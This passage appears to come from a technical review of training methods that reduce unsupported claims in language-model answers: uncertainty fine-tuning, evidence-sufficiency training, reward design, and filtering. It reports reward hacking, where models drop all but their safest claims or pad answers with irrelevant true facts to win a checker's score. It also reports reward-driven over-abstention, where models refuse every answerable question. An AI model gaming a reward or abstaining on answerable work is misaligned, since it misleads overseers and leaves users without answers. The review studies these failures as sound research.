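| Stage | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Statements of uncertainty | Accuracy of definite claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.7 | 27.9 | – | 38.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 13.6 | 11.4 | 3.8 | 54.5% |
| After preference training | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 65.4% |

Asking the untrained model to express uncertainty raised accuracy only to 43.6%. Training removed about three-quarters of the wrong claims, but also nearly a third of the correct ones.

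Yang and colleagues tested whether the model's uncertainty was genuine by turning each uncertain statement into a short question and asking the model to answer it. If the answer was wrong, the uncertainty was justified. After preference training, 80.7% of Mistral's uncertain statements in biographies passed this test. On LongFact, where the model already got most claims right, only 54.6% passed, so it often expressed uncertainty about facts it could recall.

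The training data also have to come from the model itself, because another model has different gaps in its knowledge. Llama 3 8B trained on edited answers from Mistral was 46.8% accurate on biographies after the fine-tuning stage, compared with 58.5% when trained on its own answers.

Too many statements of uncertainty make an answer tedious. Human raters found answers more helpful when the researchers capped these statements at 20% of the claims in the training data than when they capped them at 60%. To stay under the cap, the training answers leave out the remaining wrong claims without marking the omission. In a short answer with three supported claims about drug A, even one statement of uncertainty would be 25% of the claims and exceed the 20% cap, even though the draft leaves two of the user's questions open.

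### Learning when the evidence is enough

Both of these methods train models on what they know. For answers from a document, the model needs to learn when the document is sufficient. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, train a model on the same question with four contexts, in order of how much evidence they contain. For "Is A better than B?", the contexts could be:

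| Context | Evidence | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | A page on how to measure blood pressure | Abstain |
| C1 | The trial report on A | Abstain |
| C2 | The report and B's effect in similar patients | Answer |
| C3 | The same, plus a general leaflet on blood pressure | The same answer |

C1 matters most, because it covers the right topic but lacks a necessary fact. The researchers define a score s as the log probability that the model starts to answer minus the log probability that it abstains. A positive score means that answering is more likely. Besides training the model on the correct outputs, they add a penalty for the step from C1 to C2:

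penalty = max(0, s₁ + m) + max(0, m − s₂).

m is a safety margin. Suppose m is 1 and the model scores −0.4 on C1 and 0.7 on C2. It makes the right choice both times, but the penalty is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 because both scores are less than 1 away from zero. A second penalty applies if the score drops by more than a set amount between C2 and C3, to discourage the model from abstaining again when it sees extra text.

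They trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small model, on 2,400 questions that each take several facts to answer. The table compares their method with three others. The last column shows how often the model gave an unsupported answer to questions from a separate unanswerable set.

| Training | Abstains on C0 and C1 | Answers on C2 | Still answers on C3 | Switches at C2 | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
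| Boundary training | 93.4% | 83.3% | 71.9% | 80.7% | 9.5% |
| Special abstention token | 92.5% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 78.1% | 10.1% |
| "Sure" or "unsure" labels | 90.4% | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.2% | 16.3% |
| Sufficient contexts only | 0% | 100% | 65.8% | 0% | 77.8% |

Boundary training switches at the right point slightly more often than the abstention-token method, but it is much less stable when the context grows. The abstention-token method used the same four contexts, so boundary training's extra penalties seem to add little. With one small model and one training run, the differences between the top two rows could also be due to chance. Both methods abstained on about 23% of ordinary questions they should have answered.

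The examples with partial evidence seem necessary. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) describes a related method that needed examples of both answering and abstaining. Without examples of answering, the model always abstained, and without examples of abstaining, it always answered. Even with both, it gave unsupported answers 83% of the time when the context contained only part of the evidence, down from 100% before training.

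*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) varies the evidence similarly but trains the model to estimate its chance of success before it answers. The training target is the share of correct answers among several sampled with that evidence.

With these methods, a model either gives one short answer or abstains entirely. Compound questions would require a separate decision for each part and training data whose contexts cover only some of the parts, as Mohammadi's test cases do.

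### Why rewarding accuracy favours short answers

Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score answers, not an edited answer for every question as fine-tuning does. The model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with rewards above the group's average more likely.

If a model is rewarded for the share of its claims that are supported, it can raise its reward by leaving out everything but its safest claim. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 1.0, while an answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.9.

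| Supported claims | Share supported | Supported ÷ (total + 1) | Supported − 0.6 × total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 3.0 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 6.0 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.0 |

The third column comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, where Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) added 1 to the total to avoid dividing by zero. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that this also gives longer answers a higher score when their accuracy is the same. The last column is the reward from *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026). Each supported claim adds 0.4 and each unsupported one subtracts 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be right.

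Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested an even stricter reward, which is 1 if every sentence is supported and 0 otherwise. With a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 51.2%. The average number of claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6, and a score for how well the answers covered the question fell from 0.364 to 0.163. In early runs, answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

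Abstention can take over in the same way. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* scored a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0, which works for testing. But *KARL* (2026) reports that using fixed scores like these as a training reward can make a model abstain on everything. Suppose a model tries a hard question four times, gets it wrong three times and abstains once. The average reward is −0.75, so abstaining scores 0.75 above average and becomes more likely, even if a fifth attempt would have been right. Once every attempt is an abstention, they all get the same reward and the model stops learning.

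### Rewards for detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues add two terms to their accuracy reward. One grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims, and the other is a bonus given when a judge model prefers the answer over a reference model's answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of the reward terms and averaged the results over six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer over the original model's.

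| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

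The accuracy reward alone didn't make these answers less detailed, probably because of the added 1. It did make them less relevant, and rewarding detail reduced relevance further. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney, gave no details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A checker that only counts supported claims would give that answer a high score. The researchers trained their main model with rewards for accuracy and relevance but not for detail.

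Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method and four others but could not fully reproduce any of them. In their version of Chen and colleagues' method, the share of supported claims in biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%. They used a tenth of the original training and updated only a small set of added weights, so this doesn't refute the original result. They also trained the same model with each of the five methods, and none clearly beat the model without this training. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of the biographies from Chen and colleagues' method, and at a similar or higher rate in biographies from the other methods that wrote long answers.

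A reward can instead be based on what the answer should contain. Wang and colleagues give each question a checklist of required and optional points, written by two language models and merged by a third. An answer gets up to 0.8 for covering the required points, and gets credit for optional points only if it covers all the required ones. The table shows the DeepSeek model's results.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims |
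|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| Support and checklist | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 |
| Checklist only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |

Here the checklist restored coverage with almost no loss of support. Results with Qwen3 4B were weaker. Its share of fully supported answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2% with the support reward, but only to 25.8% when the researchers added the checklist.

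The last row shows the opposite failure, in which a model covers more by adding unsupported claims. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that training on coverage alone made answers so wordy and error-prone that judges preferred them to the original model's answers only 10.6% of the time on one set of medical questions. Requiring each part of an answer to be both necessary and correct raised that rate to 68.0%.

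A checklist could also reward omission notices. For drug A, the required points would be the 9 mmHg result, the exclusion of people with kidney disease, and the lack of any test of B in the trial. An answer containing only c1 would cover one of the three. But someone has to identify the gaps to put on the list, which takes the same coverage check as before.

Rewarding models for supported answers also has the side effect of favouring copying from the source, according to *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026). Copied sentences can be dull and poorly suited to the question, but they avoid strengthening the source's claims, since a copied "most" does not become "all".

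### Training compared with filtering

A filter adds computation to every answer, because the system has to split, score and merge each one. Training moves most of the computation to before the model is used. Franzmeyer and colleagues fine-tuned their smaller models in five to six hours on one A100, a data-centre chip, not counting the work of producing the training examples. Reinforcement learning takes far more computation because a program has to check every answer the model tries. Chen and colleagues used 40 newer H100 chips for training and another 32 for checking claims, after cutting the time per check from two minutes to under five seconds. A developer who can access a model only through its provider's interface can often filter its answers but not retrain it.

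A filter is also easier to adjust. The developer can make it stricter by recalculating the cut-off, whereas most of these training methods would require another round of training.

Training doesn't guarantee how accurate new answers will be. The 87% that Franzmeyer and colleagues report is the share of correct claims and steps in their tests, so many of the answers could still contain at least one error. A developer who needs a bound on the error rate can add a calibrated filter after the trained model or, without retraining, calibrate a rule for which sampled answers to accept. A better model should need fewer deletions, but the developer has to recalibrate after every round of training.

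The two approaches differ most in what a reviewer can inspect. When the filter deletes c3, a log can record the claim, its score of 0.62 and the cut-off of 0.72. A reviewer can then see that the filter removed a true limit and correct the rule. If a trained model leaves out the exclusion, it may never have written that claim. The reviewer would have to read the trial report to notice the omission, and even then couldn't tell whether the model had overlooked the exclusion or learned to leave such claims out.

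Liu and Wang train a model to list its claims, with a confidence for each, before it writes the answer. A cut-off then removes the low-confidence claims, leaving a partial list. They train confidence and accuracy separately, because a model that learns both from one reward tends to give every claim high confidence. The filtering depends on how well the confidences separate correct claims from wrong ones. On FactBench, a set of difficult user questions, a correct claim got a higher confidence than a wrong one about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

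*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to label each step of its reasoning "reliable" or "unreliable" and answer from the reliable steps. A reader of the reasoning can see which steps the model labelled unreliable. This training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score for accuracy and helpfulness on five test sets from 61.5 to 71.8, while training it to abstain on whole questions lowered the score to 24.2. It also made Qwen3 models' answers 56% to 63% shorter.

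The labels also appear to affect what the model writes. When the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the answers got longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. But the labels record doubts only about steps that the model wrote down, so if the reasoning about drug A never mentions kidney disease, there is no label on that point to inspect.

To find such omissions, a developer can give the trained model documents whose important limits people have listed, and count how many of those limits its answers mention. Running the model from before this training on the same documents would show which limits the model stopped mentioning after training.
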